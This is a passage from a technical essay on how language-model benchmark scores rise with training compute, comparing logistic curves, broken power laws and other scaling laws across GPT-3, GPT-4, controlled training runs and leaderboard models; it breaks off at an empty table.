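| Factual questions | below trend | below trend | no score |
| Average | on trend | on trend | on trend |

ARC-Challenge is the harder version of ARC-Easy, DROP combines reading with arithmetic, and WinoGrande is a large set of Winograd questions. PaLM also improved greatly on ANLI, but there was no fitted curve to compare that result with.

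The bottom row overstates the agreement. The newer models benefited from two or three years of better methods, so they should have outperformed models built to GPT-3's recipe with the same compute. Finnveden concluded for this reason that PaLM was really somewhat below the trend, and the same reasoning applies to GPT-4. GPT-3 had also slightly underperformed its scaling law, which put it too far to the left on the graph and made the step to PaLM look larger. All three checks are within 2 OOMs of GPT-3, so they provide little evidence about a ceiling 5 or 6 OOMs away.

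### A single curve 12 OOMs wide

A reader of the third and last post in Finnveden's series *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023) inferred from its graphs that models were less than 2 OOMs from 95% performance. Finnveden preferred the graph fitted to GPT-3 and PaLM, which covered more benchmarks, and estimated from it that 90% was about 1 OOM away and 95% about 3 OOMs away.

If these two points lay on one logistic curve, they would determine its slope. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 2.20 at 90% and 2.94 at 95%. A difference of 0.75 over 2 OOMs gives k ≈ 0.37, so the width, 4.39/k, would be about 12 OOMs. The midpoint would be at about 5.9 OOMs less compute than the 90% point.

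This curve is implausible at low compute. It would give a model trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP a normalised score of about 28% if extrapolated from PaLM, or 22% if extrapolated from GPT-4. Yet Krajewski and colleagues used models trained with less compute than that to measure the score from guessing on several of the same benchmarks. The slope is also very sensitive to rounding. If the two marks were really 1.5 and 2.5 OOMs away, the width would be 5.9 OOMs, and if they were 0.5 and 3.5 OOMs away, it would be 17.6.

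A better explanation is that the average combines curves that reach the top at different times. Take ten hypothetical benchmarks, all with a slope of 1 and therefore a width of 4.4 OOMs. Nine have their midpoints 3.3 OOMs in the past, and the tenth has its midpoint 3 OOMs in the future. After 1 more OOM of compute, the nine are at 98.7% and the tenth is at 12%, for an average of 90%. After 3 OOMs, the nine are above 99.8% and the tenth is at 50%, for an average of about 95%. This reproduces Finnveden's two readings even though no benchmark is wider than 4.4 OOMs. The average takes two OOMs to go from 90% to 95%, while each of the nine took three quarters of an OOM. The average takes 6.4 OOMs to go from 10% to 90%, far less than 12.

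When the average score is near the top of its range, the easy benchmarks have almost no errors left. Most of the remaining errors are on the benchmarks that improve last or most slowly with compute, so these determine how fast the average approaches 100%. An average of differing curves therefore has a longer upper tail than a typical benchmark's curve, and a logistic curve fitted only to that tail will be much too wide for a typical benchmark.

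Finnveden's ceilings were partly guesses, so the extrapolations may also overstate the compute needed to approach saturation. If the true ceiling were 97% of the assumed one, a curve with a slope of 0.37 would reach 95% of the assumed ceiling 2.5 OOMs after it reached 95% of the true one.

### Sigmoids or broken power laws

Ethan Caballero, a machine learning researcher, objected to the 2023 post on the grounds that sigmoids do not extrapolate accurately. Caballero recommended broken power laws, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) had set out in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, an ordinary power law is a straight line. A broken one is a chain of nearly straight segments with smooth bends between them. With one bend, or "break", it is

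error = a + b · C^(−c₀) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The error is a floor plus the product of an initial power law and a correction factor. The correction factor is close to 1 when compute is far below the break at d, and steepens the line by c₁ when compute is far above it. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is. Each further break adds another correction factor with its own three constants.

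This formula gives exactly a logistic curve in log compute when the error starts flat at the level of guessing (c₀ = 0) and c₁ times f equals 1. A logistic curve is symmetric, so scores approach the ceiling at the same rate as they leave the floor, whereas a broken power law allows the two rates to differ. For example, halving c₁ in a logistic curve with k = 1, while keeping the other constants fixed, lengthens the climb from 4.4 to 6.0 OOMs, with 2.5 in the lower half and 3.5 in the upper half.

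Caballero and colleagues tested how well their formula, the broken power law, predicts results at larger scales than those used to fit it. It gave the best predictions on 75% of 20 language tasks and 69% of a larger set of image classification tasks. One of the four rival formulas, which includes the logistic curve as a special case, was best on none of the language tasks and 14% of the image tasks. These comparisons bear only partly on Finnveden's graphs, because their horizontal axis was the amount of training data and half of the language tasks measured the loss in predicting or translating text. The broken power law was best on seven of the ten language tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests.

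Finnveden replied that the data looked much too noisy to extrapolate from the last few points. A compromise might be to fit a separate power law to the points above about 50%. Finnveden took Caballero's objection to mean that how fast models rise above guessing is a poor predictor of how fast they approach the maximum score, and found this plausible. If it is true, the lower halves of the GPT-3 curves, where much of the data lay, are of little use for estimating how many more OOMs of compute models need to approach the maximum.

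Noise is a legitimate concern when fitting a broken power law to the GPT-3 series, because the formula has six constants even with one break, and the series has only eight models. Fixing the floor, the ceiling and the flat start in advance would still leave three constants, compared with two for a logistic curve. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of measurements may not be enough to fit their formula. They also show that some bends are unpredictable in principle. When they trained models to add four-digit numbers, the curve bent sharply at about 415 training examples, and their predictions were accurate only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to 415 examples. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) groups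 broken power laws with other methods that produce a single best curve, and proposes estimating a range of possible curves instead.

With more data, the broken power law does not clearly win either. Krajewski and colleagues compared a version with one break against their own simpler law, in which the logarithm of accuracy follows a power law. They fitted both to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The simpler law was off by 2.0 percentage points on average and the broken one by 2.5, and each was better on six of the twelve benchmarks. The results varied even among benchmarks from the GPT-3 set:

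| Benchmark | Error of the simpler law (points) | Error of the broken power law (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| WinoGrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |

A factor of 6.7 is only 0.8 OOMs, so this test cannot show which law would work over the 5 or 6 OOMs of the 2020 forecast. Sigmoids are also still in use. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits HellaSwag with a power law in ln(p / (1 − p)) and finds the result similar to a sigmoid. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken power law to several inputs at once, including model size and amount of data. That would suit the GPT-3 series, where the ratio of data to parameters varies between models, but a formula with more inputs needs even more measurements.

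### Scores since the forecast

The table below gives a rough estimate of the slope for each of the four benchmarks. Each estimate comes from a logistic curve through the few-shot scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-3 and GPT-4, with an assumed ceiling of 100%. The two models are 1.8 OOMs of physical compute apart. DROP gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Slope k | Width (OOMs) | From GPT-3 to 90% normalised (OOMs) | From GPT-3 to 95% normalised (OOMs) |
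|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 96.3% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DROP | 36.5 | 80.9 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| HellaSwag | 79.3% | 95.3% | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| WinoGrande | 77.7% | 87.5% | 0.5 | 9.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |

All four are narrower than 12 OOMs, and three are narrower than 5. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag passed 90% normalised accuracy within 2 OOMs of GPT-3, whereas Finnveden had expected near-optimal scores to take at least 3. WinoGrande would reach 95% only after 5.6 OOMs, in the middle of the central forecast, so any average that included it would rise more slowly. Ambiguous questions may account for part of that distance, which falls to 3.6 OOMs if they put WinoGrande's true ceiling at 94%.

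These widths count only physical compute, but GPT-4 also had better algorithms and data. If those improvements were worth 1 OOM of compute, all the widths would grow by 56%, to between 3.5 and 14 OOMs. There is evidence that such gains are substantial. Krajewski and colleagues report errors both in percentage points and as a share of the true score, which together imply that their larger models averaged about 80% on HellaSwag. They trained these models with 6 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²² FLOP, between a fiftieth and an eighth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which scored almost the same.

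Leading developers now rarely publish results on the GPT-3 benchmarks and have moved on to harder ones. GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on the much harder GPQA Diamond suggests that it would make few mistakes on school science, though the score isn't direct evidence of how well it handles pronouns or reading comprehension. Grok 4's training run was 3.2 OOMs larger than GPT-3's. *From AGI to ASI* puts the gain from algorithms at threefold per year, which would add another 2.4 OOMs between 2020 and 2025, for a total of 5.6 OOMs of effective compute. If current models are close to the ceiling on all the GPT-3 benchmarks, that is consistent with the forecast of 5 to 6 OOMs, but fewer OOMs might also have been enough. Measuring how many OOMs the last ten points took would require few-shot scores from a series of models between GPT-4 and the present ones.

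## Controlled training runs and individual tasks

Researchers can keep improvements in algorithms and data from affecting a measured width by training a series of models themselves, using one architecture and one text mixture and varying little besides scale. Within such a series, effective compute is physical compute times a constant, so the width in OOMs is the same for both. Training a series is expensive, which limits these studies to models far smaller than the leading ones.

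### A power law for the logarithm of accuracy

The models that Krajewski and colleagues trained range from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters. All of them learned from the same mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. In the main series, each model saw 20 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that the Chinchilla law recommends, and the largest run took 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. With Q for normalised accuracy and C for compute, their law is

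−ln Q = A / C^α

Each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by 10^α. If α is 0.3, the divisor is 2, so a model with 37% accuracy (−ln Q = 1) improves to 61% with ten times the compute and 78% with a hundred times.

The width follows from writing the law down for two accuracies, q₁ and q₂, and dividing one equation by the other. The constant A cancels, which leaves

OOMs from q₁ to q₂ = log₁₀[ln(1/q₁) / ln(1/q₂)] / α

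Between 10% and 90%, the ratio in the brackets is 2.303/0.105, or 21.9, and its logarithm is 1.34. The width is therefore 1.34/α. The table applies this to the fitted exponents. (The columns of the paper's own coefficient table have the wrong headings. The exponent is minus the natural logarithm of the column headed A, a reading that reproduces the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper.)

| Benchmark | Exponent α | Width (OOMs) | Midpoint (FLOP) | 90% threshold (FLOP) |
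|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 0.27 | 5.0 | 10^18.8 | 10^21.9 |
| LAMBADA | 0.18 | 7.4 | 10^19.9 | 10^24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 4.7 | 10^20.8 | 10^23.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.18 | 7.3 | 10^20.9 | 10^25.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.15 | 8.7 | 10^21.1 | 10^26.4 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.37 | 3.6 | 10^22.1 | 10^24.3 |
| WinoGrande | 0.23 | 5.9 | 10^22.4 | 10^26.0 |
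| TriviaQA | 0.21 | 6.5 | 10^22.6 | 10^26.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 7.2 | 10^23.0 | 10^27.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.18 | 7.6 | 10^23.1 | 10^27.8 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 0.13 | 10.4 | 10^24.7 | 10^31.0 |
| LBPP (harder programs) | 0.14 | 9.7 | 10^25.9 | 10^31.9 |

The widths run from 3.6 to 10.4 orders of magnitude, with a median of 7.2. GSM8K rises fastest, probably in part because a tenth of the training text was mathematics. When the team trained a second series of models on ordinary web text alone, scores on the maths and coding benchmarks stayed no better than guessing. A benchmark's width and midpoint therefore depend on the training data as well as the questions.

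No benchmark went from 10% to 90% within the range of the experiments, which ran from about 10^18 to 10^22.6 FLOP. Only SciQ reached 90%, but the law puts its 10% mark at 10^16.8 FLOP, where the team treated models as guessing. The 90% marks for the other eleven benchmarks are extrapolations, by more than 9 OOMs in the case of LBPP.

### The slow approach to the ceiling

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this law is a Gompertz curve, an S-shape that rises quickly from the floor and approaches the ceiling slowly. It is steepest at a normalised accuracy of 37%, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. The next table compares the two curves for the median exponent of 0.185, with the logistic curve's slope set so that it agrees with the power law at 10% and 50%.

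| Part of the climb | Power law (OOMs) | Logistic curve (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 50% to 90% | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 90% to 99% | 5.5 | 3.1 |

These two curves would be hard to tell apart with data from only the lower half of the climb, but the first gives a width of 7.2 OOMs and the second gives 5.6. The distance from the midpoint to 99% would be 9.9 OOMs on the first and 5.9 on the second. The experiments covered only the lower half on several of the twelve benchmarks, including HumanEval and LBPP.

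A ceiling below 100% would shorten the tail. Krajewski and colleagues tried fitting the ceiling to the data. It stayed at 100% for seven benchmarks and fell to 90% for PIQA, 91% for HellaSwag and 95% for LAMBADA. For HellaSwag, this cut the average error in predicting larger models from 3.0 to 0.8 percentage points. But GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, above the fitted ceiling whether the 91% is a raw score or a normalised one (equivalent to 93% raw). The fitted ceilings for WinoGrande and WebQS were 78% and 51%, which the team considers unlikely to be correct.

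GPT-4 also provides a rough test of the original law far outside its range. At 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 500 times the compute of the largest run, the fitted curves give raw scores of 97% on HellaSwag, 93% on WinoGrande and 82% on ARC-Challenge. OpenAI reported 95%, 88% and 96%, so the predictions were somewhat too high for the first two and far too low for the third. GPT-4's better training recipe or a difference in how the two groups posed the questions may explain the ARC-Challenge result. The better recipe cannot explain the shortfall on WinoGrande, which is more likely due to ambiguous questions or an exponent that declines with scale.

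### Predicting accuracy through loss

In most earlier forecasts, researchers predicted a model's loss from its scale and then its accuracy from its loss, much as Finnveden had done with GPT-3. Loss is useful because it improves measurably even in models too small to beat guessing. It also tracks benchmark scores closely. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a correlation of about −0.95 between a compression measure of loss and scores on twelve benchmarks, across 31 models.

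Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the scores of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their loss, L, is specific to each benchmark. It measures how improbable the model finds the text of the correct answer, per byte. The two stages are

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

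where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each benchmark, with signs that make accuracy fall as loss rises. The constant E is a floor on the loss. If E is high, accuracy levels off below 100% no matter how much compute goes into training, so in this model a benchmark may never reach the 90% mark.

Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two target models. The larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the biggest run on the ladder, or 2.3 OOMs more. The predictions were within about two points on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and a test of social reasoning, but 10 and 11 points too low on ARC-Challenge for the two targets. The average error over eight benchmarks was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. Bhagia and colleagues excluded WinoGrande and the yes-or-no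 test BoolQ because scores on them did not rise steadily along the ladder, so these averages make individual benchmarks look somewhat more predictable than they are.

Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting benchmark scores directly was more accurate than predicting loss first and then converting it to a score. When they predicted the larger models' scores from the smaller ones, the direct law was off by 1.5 points on average. The two-stage method was off by 4.4 points when it converted loss to scores with a straight line and 4.7 when it used a logistic curve. They attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss, which carry through to the second stage and add to that stage's own error. The averages match the errors on five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison apparently did not include maths, coding or open factual questions.

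Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for MMLU and HellaSwag, where predicting in two steps was more accurate than predicting in one. The studies are hard to reconcile because Bhagia and colleagues extrapolated much further and could not have tested the direct law, which was published a year later. The direct law is simpler and has been more accurate over short distances, but nobody has shown that it would still be more accurate over 2 OOMs.

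Average scores over many benchmarks are easier to predict than scores on single tasks with either method. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the average error rate over 17 tasks falls exponentially as loss declines towards its floor. They predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, using small runs that together took a twentieth of that model's training compute. They caution that errors on single tasks can be difficult to predict.

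Part of the reason is that averaging cancels some of the error. If the errors in 17 predictions are independent and typically 5 points each, the error in their average is typically 1.2 points. Tasks that improve abruptly at different scales also blend into a smooth curve when averaged. However, Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks from a set of 46 because at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored 10 points above guessing on each, so the tasks are not a random sample.

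### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

Scores on some tasks stay flat over a long range of compute and then rise suddenly. Wei and colleagues named these *emergent abilities* in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as performance that is random until a certain scale and well above random beyond it. Examples include multi-step reasoning, some specialised coding tasks and many tasks in BIG-bench. If such rises are common, single tasks could go from low to near-saturated scores over a much narrower range of compute than the widths above, and early scores would give little warning of the rise.

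Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness often comes from the scoring, because many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they showed that most apparent jumps disappear under smoother measures. These include the probability a model gives to the right answer and edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

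For example, suppose a problem has ten steps, and mistakes on different steps are independent. If the chance of getting each step right follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1 and a midpoint at 10²² FLOP, the chance of getting all ten right is that chance raised to the tenth power.

| Training compute (FLOP) | One step right | All ten steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 27% | 0.0002% |
| 10²² | 50% | 0.1% |
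| 10²³ | 73% | 4% |
| 10²⁴ | 88% | 28% |
| 10²⁵ | 95% | 62% |
| 10²⁶ | 98% | 83% |
| 10²⁷ | 99.3% | 93% |

Between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, the model's skill at each step nearly doubles, while the score for whole problems stays near zero. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 28% and rising fast. All-or-nothing scoring narrows the curve only from 4.4 OOMs to 3.2, but it moves the midpoint 2.6 OOMs later. With a hundred steps instead of ten, the width is 3.1 OOMs and the midpoint is 5 OOMs later than for a single step. Tasks that draw on exactly the same skill can therefore have widely separated midpoints if they differ in length.

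The power law for log accuracy can also arise from tasks with many steps. If the error rate per step is small and falls as a power of compute, then −ln Q for the whole chain is the number of steps times that error rate, which is A / C^α. With an exponent of 0.185, ten times the compute would remove about a third of the errors at each step. This is only one possible explanation of the law, and Krajewski and colleagues do not offer one.

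Allowing several attempts has the reverse effect. A model that solves a coding problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. In the logistic example, counting the best of ten attempts would move the midpoint 2.6 OOMs earlier. The actual shift would be smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and so its attempts are not independent.

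The question format also affects how suddenly scores rise. In one format, the model is given only the question, and the evaluator picks the option whose text the model rates as most probable. In another, the model is given all the options and must reply with a letter. Bhagia and colleagues used the first format because it shows progress at all scales, whereas models need several billion parameters before they can handle the second. A benchmark in the second format would show a sudden rise that partly reflects learning to match letters to answers.

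Scoring does not explain every abrupt rise. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes from later work that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it. Chance also affects some jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the point in training at which an ability appears is random in Pythia, a public series of language models. It also confirmed an earlier finding that models of the same size, trained from different random starting values, can differ in whether they acquire an ability. On such a task, scores would rise abruptly in a single series of models but more gradually when averaged over many repeated series. The average is the right basis for forecasting a typical model's score, but a developer who can afford only one large run may get a different result.

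### How regular are single tasks?

In May 2022, Alyssa Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested whether large recent gains on a task predicted large further gains. For each BIG-bench task, Vance compared PaLM's gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters with its gain from 62 to 540 billion. The earlier gains explained only 4% of the variation in the later ones. Earlier gains were no better at predicting later ones for DeepMind's Gopher models, on either BIG-bench or the subjects of MMLU, and converting percentages to log-odds did not help.

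Commenters objected that scores on individual tasks are noisy, since many tasks have only about 100 questions. Vance answered that pure noise would produce a negative correlation, not zero. If the middle model is lucky on a task, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. The reply is correct, but noise could still cancel a real positive correlation. On 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, which is enough to hide a correlation of 0.5 between true gains that vary by about 7 points from task to task. Vance thought the two were unlikely to cancel in every comparison. In several comparisons, though, the smaller models scored close to chance on MMLU, so their gains contained almost no information about a trend.

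Another commenter proposed that scores on individual tasks rise quickly, over less than a hundredfold increase in model size, and start rising at unpredictable points. Few tasks would then improve during both steps up in model size, so the correlation would be near zero. Single tasks would also go from low to near-saturated scores over a much narrower range than the benchmarks Krajewski's team studied. This is possible because a benchmark's items can improve at different scales, which widens the range for the benchmark as a whole. But gradual improvement with noisy scores could produce the same correlation, and three model sizes are too few to distinguish these explanations. Across different model families, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found single tasks less predictable than the aggregate but more predictable than chance.

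Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, was very noisy, or rose in a sudden "breakthrough".

Some of the 61% of tasks counted as irregular may still have an S-shaped curve. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as regular only if its score was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, and they name the sigmoid as an example of a breakthrough. Their models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so a task with no apparent trend may be one that none of them could do yet. A narrow range of losses can also hide a trend. Lourie and colleagues give the example of BoolQ, which looked trendless in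 a second set of models that covered a small range of losses but showed a clearer trend in Gadre's wider set.

Other irregularities are harder to dismiss. Scores on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, rose and fell with scale in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in the other set of experiments, where the questions had more answer options and details of the models differed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on some tasks declines with scale, or declines before it recovers. Width is undefined for a curve that does not rise.

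The smooth laws of Krajewski's team are compatible with the 39% figure because they describe twelve well-known benchmarks, most with many questions, and leave out scores within 5 points of guessing. Even within those runs, some MMLU subjects predicted the overall MMLU score much better than others. Accuracy on sociology explained 99% of the variation in the overall score, but college chemistry explained only 40% and "global facts" 24%.

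### Widths and midpoints on one recipe

Krajewski and colleagues also averaged the normalised scores on ten of their benchmarks, omitting GSM8K and LBPP, and found that the average follows the same kind of power law as single benchmarks, with an error of 1.2 points on larger models. The average of the ten fitted curves rises from 10% at about 10^18.3 FLOP to 90% at about 10^26.6 FLOP. This width of 8.3 OOMs is about one OOM more than the median for the ten separate curves.

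The midpoints lie almost as far apart as the curves are wide. They span 7.1 OOMs, from SciQ to LBPP, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The seven of the twelve midpoints that fall within the range of the experiments span 3.6 OOMs. The 90% thresholds are more scattered, spanning 10 OOMs with a standard deviation of 2.9, because WebQS and LBPP, the two benchmarks with the latest midpoints, also have two of the lowest exponents. The values for both are extrapolated, however. Without them, the midpoints span 4.3 OOMs and the 90% thresholds 5.9.

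A typical width of about 7 OOMs is larger than three of the four estimates from GPT-3 and GPT-4. On HellaSwag, the controlled runs give a width of 4.7 OOMs, close to the 4.6 estimated from GPT-3 and GPT-4. On ARC-Challenge, the two methods give 7.2 and 2.2, but the 7.2 figure comes from a curve that underestimated GPT-4's score by 14 points. For benchmarks on which the small models had barely begun to improve, the widths from controlled runs are probably too uncertain to show which estimate is more accurate.

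Even the largest of these runs used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute. The models were trained only to predict text, without the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers now add, which can change benchmark scores considerably. Researchers also have to use easy tests for small models, because a benchmark on which every model guesses yields no curve. This excludes the tasks with the latest midpoints, so the spread in midpoints is probably larger across all the tasks language models might eventually perform than across these twelve.

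## Comparisons across released models

Released models reach much larger scales than the controlled runs, and most have had the later training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. But developers use different data and methods, so a curve through models from many developers mixes the effect of compute with the effects of those differences.

### The same compute, different capabilities

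In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried to separate these effects in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families (sets of models that share a recipe but differ in size). They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of scores that best capture how models differ. The first sum, roughly an average of all eight scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Within each family, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

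In a simplified version with one capability score S, their model has two steps:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b·S + c

S = θ·z + ν

p is normalised accuracy and z is log compute. The constants b and c are specific to the benchmark, and θ and ν are specific to the model family. Substituting the second line into the first gives a logistic curve in log compute with slope k = bθ, so the width is 4.39/(bθ) and differs between families on the same benchmark.

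The fitted θ ranged from 0.13 per order of magnitude for OPT, a 2022 series from Meta, to 0.58 for CodeLlama, a later series specialised in programming. These values imply that any benchmark would span 4.5 times as many orders of magnitude of compute for OPT as for CodeLlama. This probably overstates the difference. S is a weighted average of raw scores, so it must flatten near the level of guessing, and the OPT series consists largely of small models that scored near that level on the harder tests.

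Model families also differ in capability at a given amount of compute. According to the fitted lines, a model from Alibaba's first Qwen series trained with 10^23 FLOP matches a Llama-2 model trained with about 10^23.5 FLOP, while a model from the older BLOOM series trained with the same compute matches a Llama-2 model trained with about 10^22.5. The recipe alone therefore accounts for a difference of a full OOM in equivalent Llama-2 compute.

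Ruan and colleagues also found that tasks known for sudden, "emergent" jumps follow smooth sigmoids on the capability scale. Curves fitted to models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 predicted the scores of stronger ones. A single family usually has only three to five sizes, which can make a steep curve look like a jump. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models are 0.7 OOMs of compute apart, so scores on a task with a slope of 8, and hence a width of 0.55 OOMs, could go from low to near-saturated between them. Models from other families provide the missing points on the curve.

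### A curve through the best models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, accounted for differences in training recipe by looking only at the best results for each amount of compute. They asked what score a developer could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute (used for the main stage of learning from text) and good post-training (later stages such as instruction tuning and reinforcement learning).

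Most of the data came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. It lists 4,576 models, many of them variants that users made from the same few base models. Compute estimates exist for 3,663 of these, from about 10^20.4 to 10^25 FLOP. The estimate for each variant includes only its base model's pretraining compute. The team also evaluated some 2,400 models that were newer or missing from the leaderboard.

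Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of training compute, which is the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed. They did not use ordinary regression because it would draw a curve through the middle of the scores, where many models have had poor or irrelevant post-training. Their method minimizes a total penalty, adding 0.98 for each point by which a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point by which a model scores below it. If 2 of 100 models are above the curve and 98 are below, raising it slightly reduces the penalty by 2 × 0.98 per point and increases it by 98 × 0.02 per point. Both are 1.96, so moving the curve slightly would not lower the total.

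The single best model's score is a poor basis for comparison because it tends to rise with the number of models people train, and one suspicious result can determine it. For example, one model with about a billion parameters, which its creator named "Benchmaxx," scored 83% on one benchmark, while the next best variant of the same base model scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but note that such isolated results can come from training on the test.

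The curve has the form

score = y₀ + L·σ(a + βz), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The floor is y₀, the ceiling is y₀ + L, and β is the same as the slope k. A numerical fit sets all four constants, keeping the ceiling at or below 100% and the slope at or above zero.

When the fitted ceiling is below 100%, a small width can mean that scores soon level off rather than that the benchmark is soon solved. For example, if a four-option test has a fitted floor of 25% and a fitted ceiling of 60%, the 90% mark of the climb is a raw score of 56.5%. With a ceiling of 100%, a model would need a raw score of 92.5% to reach 90% normalised accuracy. With a β of 2, the fitted climb would take only 2.2 OOMs, but the curve would stay below 60% however much compute was added.

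Zhang and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a flat line, a step function and a more flexible rising curve, fitting each to models from one period and testing it on models from the next. When predicting the share of later models that would score below the curve, the sigmoid was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the flexible curve and 3.6 for the flat line. On the asymmetric measure used for fitting, the sigmoid did only 21% better than the flat line. Compute helps to predict the top scores, but these data do not constrain the shape of the curve very tightly.

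### From slope to width on BIG-Bench Hard

Zhang and colleagues report scores but not slopes. An independent rerun of their code, *Capability boundaries are estimated via smoothed pinball-loss quantile regression*, gives the slope for one of the six benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult tasks from BIG-Bench. With the published settings, β is 0.366, which corresponds to a width of 12 orders of magnitude.

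That figure depends heavily on λ, the weight of a penalty in the fitting code. The code adds the penalty, λβ², to keep the fit stable, and it favours gentle slopes. The next table shows how the BBH results change with λ. The last column gives the largest change this causes in any of the six benchmarks' fitted scores at 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Penalty weight λ | Slope β for BBH | Width (OOMs) | Largest change at 10²⁴ FLOP (points) |
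|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.759 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.631 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.001 (published) | 0.366 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.227 | 19.3 | 0.6 |

The width varies almost eightfold, while the fitted scores at 10²⁴ FLOP barely change. Zhang and colleagues wanted to predict scores at a given amount of compute, and the penalty does little harm to those predictions, but it largely determines the measured width.

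The formula in the paper adds the penalty to the sum of the errors over all models, but the code adds it to the average, which gives the penalty 3,663 times as much weight relative to the data. Under the written formula, the penalty would have been almost negligible and the width would have been close to 2.5 OOMs.

Neither number is a good estimate of how much compute it takes to raise BBH scores from chance to near-perfect. The 12-OOM estimate is largely due to the penalty and extends far beyond the 4.6 OOMs the data cover. The 2.5-OOM estimate covers the rise to a fitted ceiling that may be well below 100%.

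In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues fitted the log-odds of the top scores on two other benchmarks to the logarithm of model size, allowing the slope to change over time. In the latest period the slope was 0.76 for MATH Level 5 and 0.47 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The climb from low to near-saturated scores therefore takes about 1.6 times as many orders of magnitude of model size on MMLU-Pro as on MATH Level 5. The true ratio is probably somewhat smaller, because the analysis did not correct for guessing, which raises low scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU-Pro.

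### Which curves moved

If better recipes let developers reach higher scores with the same compute, later models should score above a curve fitted to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the other three covering each quarter from then to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against the models of the following period.

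The table combines their scores with results from two other parts of the rerun, the median fits from *At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the estimated 0.98-quantile boundary reaches 0.539 accuracy* and a count of later models from *Unlike the stable boundaries for BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, and MUSR*. If nothing had changed, at most about 2% of later models should lie above the earlier curve.

| Benchmark | Top curve at 10²⁴ FLOP | Median curve at 10²⁴ FLOP | Later models above the earlier top curve |
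|---|---|---|---|
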